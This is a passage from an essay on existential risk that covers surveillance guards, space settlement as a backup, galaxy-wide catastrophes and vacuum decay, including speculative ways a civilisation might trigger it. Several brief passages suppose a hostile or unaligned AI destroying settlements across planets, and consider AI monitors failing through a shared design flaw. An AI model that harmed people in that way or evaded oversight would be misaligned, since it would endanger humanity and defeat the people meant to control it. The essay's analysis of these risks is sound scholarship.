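Each new group that controlled the system would also bring a risk of tyranny. If the chance of rulers making their power permanent and oppressive were 1% per century, the cumulative chance would pass 20% after about 2,200 years and 50% after about 6,900. A safeguard that seemed worth having for a few centuries could therefore be a bad choice in the long run.

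A well-meaning government could do permanent damage too, by locking in an injustice it never recognised. An institution that banned philosophical inquiry to keep its values from drifting could not discover its mistakes.

Some permanence might still be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people may want to protect basic rights permanently, and that some stability may be needed to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. An institution could resist all change except through a few processes that people had approved, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But someone could use any of those processes to weaken its protections, so an institution can't be both completely secure and completely open to correction.

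### How likely is a black ball?

Whether any of this is worth considering depends on how likely the world is to be vulnerable. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the possibility seriously but questions several parts of Bostrom's account. He proposes an alternative "Friendly World Hypothesis" that people are extremely unlikely to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even if they never leave the semi-anarchic condition.

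Bostrom argues that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, people will eventually draw it. That doesn't follow if the urn is too large to empty. Nielsen observes in a footnote that there are so many possible materials and devices that most technologies will never be discovered, however intelligent the people or machines looking for them. A dangerous technology might therefore be possible but never found.

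But inventors don't search at random. Nielsen himself points out that people who understand nature well can look directly for dangerous possibilities, as weapons designers do. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire and would have little reason to fear one. Once they learned enough chemistry, someone could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and might set the whole surface alight. (He hasn't done the detailed calculations.)

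Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, firefighters and safety laws, and a pathogen's effects depend on people's immunity. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one society and a grey one in another that had prepared for it.

He doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Even a cheap invention that destroyed civilisation wouldn't prove that the disaster had been almost inevitable. We can only judge how plausible the hypothesis is, and those judgements vary with people's backgrounds. Nielsen suggests that physicists, chemists and biologists may find black balls easier to believe in than economists do, because they have seen simple rules produce surprising results.

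### Who would be in charge?

Political critics are more concerned with who would hold the power than with the urn. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Nathan Sears's proposal that governments treat humanity's survival as a security goal, much as they now treat national survival. They draw on research into "securitisation", in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so justify exceptional measures. In their view, whoever decides what humanity is and how to protect it gains great power. A global security elite could then pursue the interests of the strongest states and present them as everyone's.

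They also distinguish threats, which are specific and may pass, like an approaching army, from risks, which are possibilities of future harm. Because there is always another risk, emergency powers directed at risks might have no natural end, which is a particular problem for a guard that has to be permanent.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it became a foundation of the country's surveillance network. Fear of sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died in countries whose executives had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the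 disaster.

They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the organisations most likely to run a global system include those creating the dangers, such as armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies. They think people should consider stopping dangerous technologies instead, and they cite as evidence that this can work a 1976 treaty banning the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it.

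These arguments make abuse look likely, but they don't show that humanity could manage without a guard. Existing surveillance programmes are far less intrusive than Bostrom's panopticon, so their poor record is only weak evidence about whether the panopticon would work. The 1976 treaty restrained a small number of governments, which is easier than restraining everyone who could use a battery to build a weapon. Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's preferred solution, although he explicitly leaves open whether they would be desirable. Their concern is still reasonable, because his paper lists worldwide surveillance under "Policy Implications", and a government could adopt the proposal and ignore his caveats.

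Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to decide which risks are worth taking, for example through deliberative assemblies. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions than small elites and that voters are often more cautious than their governments. Democratic control wouldn't stop a lone attacker, but it could make it harder for the people running a surveillance system to use the system for their own benefit.

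### Partial guards

A government could limit its surveillance to the areas where black balls are most likely. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Governments could also require background checks for staff in certain laboratories and make it easier for those staff to report suspicious behaviour. These measures would affect far fewer people than a panopticon and would be easier to reverse. But they would protect only against dangers people had thought of, and only until the technology became easy to use elsewhere.

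Better design might make broader surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", under which several independent groups must agree before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. Nielsen goes further, though he doesn't yet have a design. He asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems had so little outside oversight, because it means designers have hardly tried to prevent abuse.

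Sharing control among several groups protects against tyranny but makes the system less reliable. If five groups must all agree and each independently has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing an emergency request, the system will fail to act in about 5% of emergencies. That is too often when a weapon is easy to make, because guarding against it requires near-perfect reliability.

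Defensive technology avoids this problem when it works, because it doesn't need to identify attackers. Air filters that stop a pathogen protect people no matter who released it. Differential technological development, discussed earlier, aims to develop defences before the weapons they counter. Nielsen notes that markets tend to supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it, and suggests exploring a tax on dangerous uses of AI. But Bostrom warns that for some technologies, attackers may keep the advantage over defenders even after every useful invention has been made.

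### A temporary guard and the long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security and then spend as long as it needs deciding what kind of future it wants. He calls this second stage the "long reflection". People would avoid irreversible choices until they had thought carefully about them, so they would be less likely to lock in one generation's mistakes.

Cremer and Kemp object that Ord leaves it to the long reflection to decide what humanity's potential is, although his definition of existential catastrophe depends on that potential. People would therefore have to achieve security before they knew what they were securing. Ord can reply that almost everyone already rejects some outcomes, such as extinction, but Cremer and Kemp think the agreement doesn't extend much further. They also object that reaching safety requires choosing between conflicting values, such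 as freedom and security, and that these choices can't wait until afterwards. They ask who is included when Ord writes that "we" will have time to think.

A long reflection would still need protection, but only for a limited time. Suppose it lasted 1,000 years and, as before, one lapse in ten would be fatal. Humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving if its guard lapsed on average once every 1,950 years. That is demanding, but far easier to achieve than one lapse in 144,000 years.

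The guard would then have to give up its power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that much of the work of creating a stable institution comes at the start, when people set up the means to enforce agreements and check essential AI systems. After that, making the institution last many times longer might take little extra work. A government created to protect a thousand years of reflection could therefore easily stay in power after they end.

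## Does settling other worlds make humanity safer?

It is very hard to build a safeguard that never fails, so people could instead try to make failure survivable by living on several worlds. If disaster struck one, the others could carry on and eventually resettle it. This would work well against dangers that strike one place at a time, but would do little against dangers that spread between worlds. A civilisation with billions of settlements might also have many more chances to start a disaster that spreads.

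### Backup copies

Suppose a settlement has a 1% chance of failing in any century. If settlements fail independently, the chance that two both fail in a given century is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three all fail is 1 in a million. As long as the survivors quickly resettle any world they lose, humanity dies out only if every settlement fails in the same century.

Any fixed number of settlements still leaves a constant risk, so catastrophe is certain eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, work out how fast the number must grow to avoid this. If each copy has a probability μ of failing in each period, and there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving forever is

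(1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

The chance of surviving forever is above zero if the risks μ^N(t) add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies, N(t), needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time. If N(t) = logₐ(t), the risk in period t is t raised to the power logₐ(μ). When a is between 1 and 1/μ, this power is below −1, so the risks add up to a finite total.

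With a 1% chance of failure, a can be any number between 1 and 100. If a is 10, for example, humanity could have one settlement for its first nine centuries, add a second in its 10th century and a third in its 100th, and continue adding one each time its age grew tenfold. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever, and after a hundred million years it would need only seven settlements. If a were 100, humanity would add a settlement only each time its age grew a hundredfold. The risk would then fall in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow for it to have any chance of lasting forever.

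This result depends on the copies failing independently. If some of them share the same fate, humanity needs more. For example, if four of eight settlements always survive or fail together, the eight are only as safe as five independent ones. If a danger could destroy every copy at once, and its probability never falls towards zero, no number of copies is enough. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to be the main risk in practice, because the chance that all the copies fail separately soon becomes tiny as copies are added. After that, more copies bring no further benefit.

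### How far can each danger reach?

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, describes settlements as "pockets" of humanity. A disaster can end civilisation only if it affects every pocket, and the same disaster is less likely to affect pockets on different worlds. He accepts that any two pockets still share some dangers.

The table is based on the way Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts dangers by their reach.

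| Reach | Examples | What would protect humanity |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war | A self-sufficient settlement on another planet |
| One star system, or several close together | Extreme stellar flares, supernovae, a stray planet that disrupts other planets' orbits | Settlements around distant stars |
| Many stars (galaxy-wide risks) | Hostile AI, self-replicating machines, vacuum decay | Prevention or active defence, because distance isn't enough |

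Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Settling Mars would deal with only a small part of the risk Ord estimates for this century. If it removed all the risk from natural disasters, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage, his total would fall from 16.7% to about 16.4%. Removing the risk from engineered pandemics as well would lower the total to 13.5%, although travellers might carry a slow-acting pathogen between planets. Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and unforeseen technologies.

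Ord thinks an unaligned AI that struck one planet would probably strike them all. If war, disease or tyranny affected one planet, the others would be somewhat more likely to suffer it too. He concludes that settling space can't by itself eliminate existential risk, and Thorstad has similar doubts.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that some settlements would probably escape even a hostile AI. A program or a dangerous idea can spread by radio only if somebody is listening. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off contact with everyone else. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

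A commenter on Rendall's post objects that an AI wouldn't need anyone to listen, because it could send machines. Sending an automated weapon to a distant world is easier than sending settlers, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks an AI would need a strange motive to hunt down hermits, and that defenders would see an attack coming. But an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have a motive. Isolation therefore seems a better defence against computer viruses and harmful ideologies than against an AI that can build spacecraft.

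### How soon could a settlement survive alone?

Gottlieb cites an estimate that it would take at least a century to build a Mars colony that could feed a million people. The colonists would also need technology at least as advanced as today's to stay alive, and they might depend on Earth for spare parts long after they could grow their own food. In a blog post responding to the popular idea of a "back-up" for civilisation, the science writer Philip Ball (2023) argues that a Mars settlement couldn't plausibly become self-sufficient in time to help with the threats we face now.

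If existential risk is 1 in 6 per century, there is a 1 in 6 chance of a catastrophe before a century-long project is finished. Settlements around other stars would take longer. Stone reports that the median forecast for the first interstellar mission on the prediction website Metaculus was 2248. At the same risk per century, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be about 1 in 3.

A settlement might help before it was fully independent. Another commenter on Rendall's post suggests that it would only have to outlast a temporary disaster on Earth, such as a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic, and then send people back. But Stone notes that almost no disaster confined to one planet would make Earth less habitable than Mars. A well-stocked shelter on Earth could provide much of the same protection, probably sooner and at far lower cost.

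Cheaper launches would weaken the objection that settling other worlds costs too much. Gottlieb reports that putting a kilogram into orbit cost $54,500 on the Space Shuttle and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket cut launch costs by a factor of 20. The company's target for its Starship, he reports, is $10 a kilogram. He also doubts that all the money for settlement would come from other work on existential risk, since many people would pay for settlement because space inspires them.

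However, Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* argues that a settlement's economic viability trades off against the security it provides. A mining town that imports its medicines and computer chips is more likely to make a profit, but less likely to survive the loss of Earth. Lankhof also expects settlement to have indirect benefits, such as better designs for disaster shelters on Earth.

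### Would the settlements fight each other?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion into space would make humanity less safe. Gottlieb summarises six of his reasons:

- Settlements would have new reasons and opportunities for war.
- People could direct asteroids towards inhabited worlds.
- Governments might relax their restraints on dangerous technologies.
- Harsh conditions in space could help totalitarian rulers.
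- Settlers' bodies and values could diverge until they saw each other as aliens.
- People would develop new and unforeseen dangerous technologies.

Émile Torres similarly argues that settlements would be too far apart for a common government to keep the peace, leading to conflict and suffering on an enormous scale. Gottlieb cites a historical analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can't control territory that a message takes more than about three months to reach. Mars is well within this limit, but a radio message to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, takes 4.2 years.

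Distance would also make war harder. Rendall compares interplanetary war to war between Europe and the Americas before they had regular contact, when fighting was difficult and probably pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, partly because they have so little to do with each other. Deudney more darkly compares settlements in the solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia, but "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that even a weapon that can destroy an island is less dangerous if it takes a long time to arrive.

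Energy weapons could strike much faster. A commenter on Rendall's post cites an estimate that a laser would be effective against a target that can react only up to about one light-second away, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. At greater distances, the target can move before the beam arrives. If that is right, lasers would threaten neighbouring habitats much more than other planets. But the estimate is informal, and it assumes that the target can dodge, which a planet can't easily do.

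Gottlieb answers some of Deudney's other points. Settlements could make it easier to redirect an asteroid towards the Earth, but also easier to deflect one, because spacecraft could set out from many places. He sees no reason for settlers to relax their rules on superintelligent AI, since they would know that distance didn't protect them from it. He takes the prospect of war between increasingly different societies more seriously. He thinks humanity should settle space, though he isn't especially confident about it.

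In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), Milan Ćirković agrees with Torres that plans for space should account for the risk of enormous suffering. But he calls Torres's picture of a lawless struggle between settlements largely flawed. He is more worried that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent humanity from flourishing in space.

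How these arguments apply depends on how far apart the settlements are. Settlements in the solar system would be close enough to trade, quarrel and attack each other within months or years. Settlements around different stars would have less to fight over, but nobody could supervise them, and one of them might start a disaster that reached all the others.

### More settlements, more ways to start a disaster

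Stone argues in his essay that expansion would create many independent civilisations, any of which might start a galaxy-wide catastrophe by accident or on purpose. He thinks the most likely motive for doing so deliberately would be to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy. He considers such an act almost inevitable across hundreds of millions of star systems over billions of years, however unlikely it is in any one of them. His argument resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with star systems in the place of individuals.

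The usual limit of backup copies is that they don't protect against some dangers. Ord explains in a comment on the essay that extra settlements fail to protect against a danger such as vacuum decay and also multiply it. If 100 billion settled systems each carried a small risk of causing vacuum decay, humanity would face 100 billion centuries' worth of that risk every century.

The two effects of settlement pull in opposite directions. Suppose there are N settlements. Each has a 1% chance per century of failing on its own, and a one in a billion chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster. While the total risk per century is small, it is about

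0.01^N + N/10⁹

The first term shrinks very quickly as people add settlements, while the second grows steadily.

| Number of settlements | Chance per century that all fail separately | Chance per century that one starts a galaxy-wide disaster | Time until the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 6,900 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 330 million | 69 million years |
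| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million | 14 billion years |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1 million | 69 million years |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 years |
| 1 billion | Practically zero | 63% | 69 years |
| 100 billion | Practically zero | Practically certain | 8 months |

The safest number of settlements is five. Having a thousand is about as dangerous as having three, and having a billion is far more dangerous than having one. The last column shows the time until somebody starts the disaster. Because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, many people could live for thousands of years after that before the disaster reached them, but humanity would already have passed the point of no return.

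The safest number of settlements hardly changes with the assumptions. If each settlement's chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster were one in a trillion, six would be safest. Ord's own example has much higher risks, 10% for a local failure and one in a million for a galaxy-wide disaster, but six is still safest. Most of the benefit of backups comes from the first few, provided they are far enough apart to fail independently.

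The example also shows why a larger civilisation might not achieve more in total. Once there are at least five settlements, the expected length of humanity's future is about a billion centuries divided by the number of settlements. A thousand settlements would last a million centuries on average, and a million would last a thousand centuries. Either way, the expected total is a billion settlement-centuries. Ord therefore warns that, in the worst case, settling other stars might add no expected value.

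For 100 billion settlements to have a combined risk of 1% per century, each could have no more than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster. Ord thinks humanity might reduce its total risk to 1% per century within a few centuries without much difficulty, but he is less sure that anyone could reduce a settlement's risk to 1 in 10 trillion. He adds that people wouldn't need to be that certain of their safety. If the laws of physics make a disaster impossible, its probability is zero even if scientists are only 99% sure of those laws.

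Stone's conclusion depends on galaxy-wide risks being real. He is certain that self-replicating machines and superintelligent AI are possible, but gives the machines only a 75% chance of being able to destroy a galactic civilisation, and the AI an 80% chance. He thinks vacuum decay would certainly destroy one, but might be impossible. He calls these numbers guesses, and thinks his list probably contains fewer than half of the real dangers.

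In 2026, Stone gave a 20 to 70% chance that galaxy-wide risks exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation. That leaves a 30 to 80% chance that expansion doesn't carry this danger. As in the earlier examples with an unknown hazard rate, averaging these cases into a single risk per settlement would wrongly imply that catastrophe is certain.

### Can an expanding civilisation avoid this?

One proposal is to send AI monitors with every expedition to stop settlers from doing anything that could destroy the galaxy. In the example above, the monitors would have to prevent all but one in 10,000 disasters to bring the risk from 100 billion settlements down to 1% per century. Even a 1% risk per century would be too high for lasting survival. If all the monitors shared a design flaw, they might miss the same danger everywhere.

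A commenter on Stone's essay argues that superintelligent AI will almost certainly exist before any interstellar civilisation, and will already control what people can do with the physical world. Stone replies that the crucial moment is when expansion becomes unstoppable. This could be when the first mission launches, which might happen before anyone has built a superintelligence capable of governing the settlers.

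Advanced civilisations may also come to share the same values. If they all agree that nobody should risk destroying the galaxy, deliberate attacks become much less likely. Stone considers this one of the best reasons to be less worried. But agreement wouldn't prevent accidents, and Ord points out that settling 100 billion worlds could multiply the risk of accidents more than a billionfold, even if everyone on them meant well.

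Ord also doubts that population matters in the same way as the number of independent systems. A well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens, so doubling its population needn't double the risk, but nothing similar restrains the most reckless star system in the galaxy. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues more optimistically that 10²⁰ people should be harder to kill than 10¹⁰. That is true of most dangers, but not of one that nobody can stop once it has begun.

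Some settlements might get too far away for a disaster elsewhere to reach them, but leaving at nearly the speed of light would not be enough. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that two spacecraft leaving in opposite directions at that speed would be out of each other's reach, and another commenter corrected this. Under special relativity, two craft that each leave at 70% of the speed of light separate at only 94% of it, so a signal or a disaster can still pass between them. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of reach, but only after about 20 billion years, according to a figure the second commenter got from an AI model.

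Even then, a disaster that spread at the speed of light could destroy everything near the centre. The only survivors would be a thin shell of settlers who had left early and rarely stopped.

Stone returned to the problem in 2026. He argues that galaxy-wide catastrophe becomes nearly inevitable only if civilisations are numerous, are powerful and make independent choices, and he looks for ways to remove at least one of these conditions.

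- **Limiting power.** If starting a disaster takes the energy of a whole star or more, a law could forbid any civilisation to control that much. But somebody would have to enforce it, and the enforcer would need enough power to cause the disaster itself. If civilisations enforced the law together instead, a few of them could pool their resources to break it.
- **Limiting divergence.** Every settlement could start with the same AI systems and receive updates about new dangers from a common centre. This would reduce the number of independent decisions, but an error or a corrupt centre could then affect every world.
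- **Limiting numbers.** People could stay in a few systems and send only robots elsewhere to collect energy and materials. Most people could instead live in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. Ord's similar list includes settlements that choose to live well with fairly simple technology.

Stone doesn't recommend any of these plans. He expects future AI systems to produce better ones, and thinks work on AI alignment is more useful for now. In the 2025 essay, he argued more firmly that people should ban interstellar travel until they know how to govern it. A permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, because it would sacrifice most of what humanity might achieve among the stars, but a temporary ban would sacrifice much less. Stone also notes that breaking a temporary ban might not be fatal, because the first interstellar ships would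 probably be slow, and faster ones could overtake them.

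## What could the wider universe do to us?

Vacuum decay could start on its own and destroy a civilisation no matter how widely it had spread. Other civilisations might also be dangerous, either by attacking us or by settling the galaxy first, and our failure to find any may be a warning. A few philosophers suggest that our universe could be a simulation that somebody might switch off. None of these dangers is likely to strike this century, but some limit how safe even a very advanced civilisation could become.

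### How empty space could decay

Physicists use "vacuum" for the state of lowest energy that space settles into when it contains no particles. There may be several such states, like valleys in a landscape. Without a push, a ball at the bottom of a high valley stays there even if a deeper one lies beyond the next hill. If our vacuum is like the high valley, it is a "false" or metastable vacuum, and the deepest valley corresponds to the true vacuum. But quantum mechanics allows a field to tunnel through the barrier between such states on rare occasions, without a push.

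The change would begin in one place, as a tiny bubble of true vacuum. Space inside the bubble has less energy, but the bubble's wall costs energy to make. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the new vacuum releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A small bubble's wall takes more energy to form than the interior releases, so the bubble shrinks and disappears. Beyond the critical radius, R = 2σ/ε, each increase in size releases more energy than it uses, and the bubble grows without stopping. Bubbles in a fizzy drink form the same way, which is why they take a moment to appear after someone opens the bottle.

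If vacuum decay began, the wall of the expanding bubble would quickly reach almost the speed of light. Fundamental particles inside would become much heavier, and atoms would collapse (Quanta Magazine, 2024). The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe" in 1980, after calculating that the space inside would probably collapse too, leaving no chance for new kinds of life.

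The main reason to suspect that our vacuum is false comes from the Higgs field, which gives fundamental particles their mass. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces other than gravity, predicts how the field's energy changes at strengths far beyond any experiment. The prediction depends mostly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark. A heavier Higgs boson makes the vacuum more stable, and a heavier top quark makes it less stable. bb.lv's *Вселенная может существовать еще триллионы лет* (2026), a Latvian news article, gives the measured masses as about 125 and 172.56 GeV respectively, where 1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton. These values put our vacuum just inside the metastable range, but it could be stable if the measurements are slightly off.

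Even if the vacuum is metastable, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in 2018 that its expected lifetime is about 10¹³⁹ years, and more than 10⁵⁸ years with 95% confidence. If the lifetime were 10⁵⁸ years, the chance of decay in the next century would be about 1 in 10⁵⁶.

These numbers are less secure than they look, because the deeper valley lies at such high energies that gravity's quantum effects, which nobody understands, might matter. *At Quanta This Week, With a Piece on Vacuum Decay* (2024), a post by the physicist who blogs at 4gravitons, warns that these effects could greatly shorten the universe's life. It treats the calculation more as a way to practise techniques than as an estimate to rely on.

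### A limit from the age of the Earth

A limit that doesn't depend on a theory of high energies would be better. Human survival can't provide one, because people could observe only a region that vacuum decay had spared. None of the Sun's other planets has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, which is evidence against some exotic disasters. But the planets' survival can't provide a limit on vacuum decay either, because a bubble travelling at almost the speed of light would reach us at practically the same moment as the light from anything it had destroyed.

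Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, it would usually destroy a region before late-forming planets there could produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if decay struck a typical region once every billion years, a planet that formed four billion years before the Earth would be about 55 times more likely to last long enough for observers to evolve.

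Tegmark and Bostrom combined this effect with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. If disasters were frequent, we would be very surprised to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. The average time between disasters is therefore more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9% confidence. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because if disasters happen at a constant rate, that wait reduces every planet's chance of survival by the same factor, whenever the planet formed.

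The stricter test puts the risk for the next century below about 1 in 11 million, and the true risk could be practically zero. This limit depends on estimates of planet formation, which Tegmark and Bostrom thought could change the results by about 20%, and assumes that the disaster rate has stayed roughly constant. They also report that the astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé found a reason to make the limit stricter. If bubbles form at a steady rate, the danger from them increases with time, because as the universe ages, a bubble could have reached us from an ever larger volume of space.

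Nobody could do anything about a natural bubble. It would give almost no warning, and nothing could escape it except what the expansion of the universe had already carried out of its reach.

### Could a particle collider cause it?

Physicists usually answer this question by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck planets and stars for billions of years. The most energetic one ever detected would have hit a stationary proton with about 50 times the effective energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. If such collisions could destroy the universe, they would probably have done so already.

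That argument has the same flaw as other arguments from survival, but Tegmark and Bostrom's limit corrects it. A report on an American collider found that potentially dangerous collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as they would in the machine. If natural collisions cause a disaster less than once in a billion years, the collider's risk is below 1 in a trillion per year.

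Alessandro Strumia, a physicist at the University of Pisa, gives a more fundamental reason for reassurance. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), he calculates that a growing bubble needs only about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. But that energy must be in the form of about 1,000 Higgs bosons within a region billions of times smaller than a proton.

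A collision between two particles almost never produces such an orderly state. Strumia estimates the probability at around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10⁴³⁴. He also finds that high-energy collisions between cosmic rays may have been far more common than physicists had assumed, because many would occur close to the stars and black holes that accelerate them. Even on his most generous assumptions, the total number of collisions is below e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, so the expected number of disasters is negligible.

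The risk from colliders this century is therefore extremely small, and this estimate is one of the better-supported ones in the field. But the same calculation limits what we can infer from cosmic rays about the distant future. No natural event has ever brought a thousand of these particles together at the required energy, so the universe's survival isn't evidence that a machine built to do so would be safe.

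### How someone might do it deliberately

*Destroying the universe*, an essay published online in 2026, examines whether a very advanced civilisation could build a machine to do this. Its author considers several methods and thinks most would fail.

Colliding many particles at once wouldn't push the Higgs field over the energy barrier that holds it in place, because a violent collision creates a hot fireball, and heat raises the barrier. A block of very dense matter wouldn't work either. Particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so raising the field makes matter heavier, which takes more energy.

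A cleaner method would be to send about 1,000 Higgs bosons inwards as a single spherical wave. Strumia's simulations show that such a wave could start a growing bubble, but making the wave is much harder. He considers producing each boson by colliding a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, with its antiparticle. The muon beams would need an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Most collisions would produce something else, and the Higgs bosons would travel less than a thousandth of a millimetre before decaying.

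The hardest part is making the wave, because every boson must be spread evenly over a sphere and converge on the centre, whereas an ordinary collision makes a boson at one point, moving in one direction. The essay's author knows of no realistic way to prepare even one pair of muons to produce such a boson, and gives a 10% chance that an advanced civilisation could do it a thousand times at once.

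Strumia, who revised his paper in 2026, also examines a method that the essay doesn't discuss. Four or more intense beams of electrons would cross at one point, creating a field that makes Higgs bosons accumulate there, much as light builds up in a laser. In his simulation, a bubble formed at a source strength of 100 in his units but not at 90.

The total energy would be modest, about as much as five litres of petrol contain. But each electron would need several million times the energy of a proton in the LHC. An accelerator using the technology assumed for the muon beams would be more than three times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Strumia calls all these schemes futuristic and unrealistic. He says this one needs a full calculation because he left out several effects that could stop it from working. If it did work, a civilisation that had never left its planetary system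 might be able to carry it out.

Tiny black holes are the most disputed way to trigger vacuum decay. Burda and colleagues argued in 2015 that a very small black hole could help a vacuum bubble form, much as a scratch in a glass helps bubbles form in a fizzy drink by providing part of their surface. Strumia and several other physicists reply that decay would still be exponentially slow.

The essay favours the sceptics, giving a 20% chance that black holes have this effect and, if they do, a 30% chance that an advanced civilisation could make suitable ones. With existing methods, accelerating particles to the necessary energy would take a machine almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Astronomers could help to settle the question by finding a natural black hole small enough to be evaporating, though they have not confirmed any. Such a black hole would already have passed through the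 dangerous sizes, so its existence would show that black holes don't trigger decay.

### Where the 25% comes from

The author's overall estimate combines instability in the Higgs field with another kind that might come from quantum gravity. String theory, a leading candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, predicts an enormous number of possible vacuums, almost all of them metastable.

| Source of instability | Chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way | Chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay if so | Combined chance |
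|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field | 70% | About 15% (Higgs wave or black holes) | About 10% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| **Either** | | | **About 25%** |

Most of the total comes from the second row, which has the weakest support. The author says nobody seems to have studied in detail how to trigger that kind of decay, and gives 20% only as a forced guess. If the Higgs field were perfectly stable, the total would still be 16%.

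For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues asked 105 researchers how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6%, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven physicists gave at least 70%, because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, mostly because they expected the Standard Model to fail at such high energies. The other six gave 50%, often to mean that nobody can know.

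Respondents agreed somewhat more about whether technology could trigger decay in a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 put the chance at zero, although five put it at 90% or more. The survey paper reports an average of 18.8%, but the answers it describes would average at least 25%, so neither figure deserves much weight.

Several respondents who answered zero argued that anything technology could do must have happened already, especially in the extreme heat just after the Big Bang. Strumia's work weakens this argument, since heat strengthens the barrier and natural collisions don't produce the orderly state required. Those who gave high answers argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. But those laws also make some particles decay too soon and limit how tightly beams can be packed. The survey included too few questions about either argument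 to settle the matter.

The chance that anyone triggers vacuum decay this century is close to zero, because every method that might work needs a machine far larger than the Earth. The 25% estimate for the distant future is one person's judgement, and a physicist could reasonably give 1% or 60%. More precise measurements of the top quark, expected from the early 2030s, could show whether the Standard Model predicts a stable vacuum, but not whether the model holds at energies millions of times higher than any collider has reached.

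### How much would survive?

An appendix to the essay gives a simple model of what would happen if triggering decay were possible. In this model, a civilisation spreads from our galaxy at the speed of light. Each time settlers reach a new galaxy, there is some chance that a bubble starts there immediately, and every bubble also spreads at the speed of light.

Because the universe is expanding, light that leaves our galaxy now can reach only a limited region, however long it travels. If the radius of this region is 1, a bubble that starts at distance d from home can spread only a further 1 − d before expansion puts everything else out of reach. A galaxy is therefore safe if no bubble starts in places from which it could arrive in time. For a galaxy at distance r from home, those places fill a fraction (1 − r²)/8 of the whole region. If the expected number of bubbles is N, the galaxy's chance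 of survival is

exp(−N(1 − r²)/8)

This is lowest for our own galaxy, where r = 0, and rises to 1 at the edge.

| Expected number of bubbles | Share of all settled galaxies that survive | Chance that our own galaxy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 64% | 29% |
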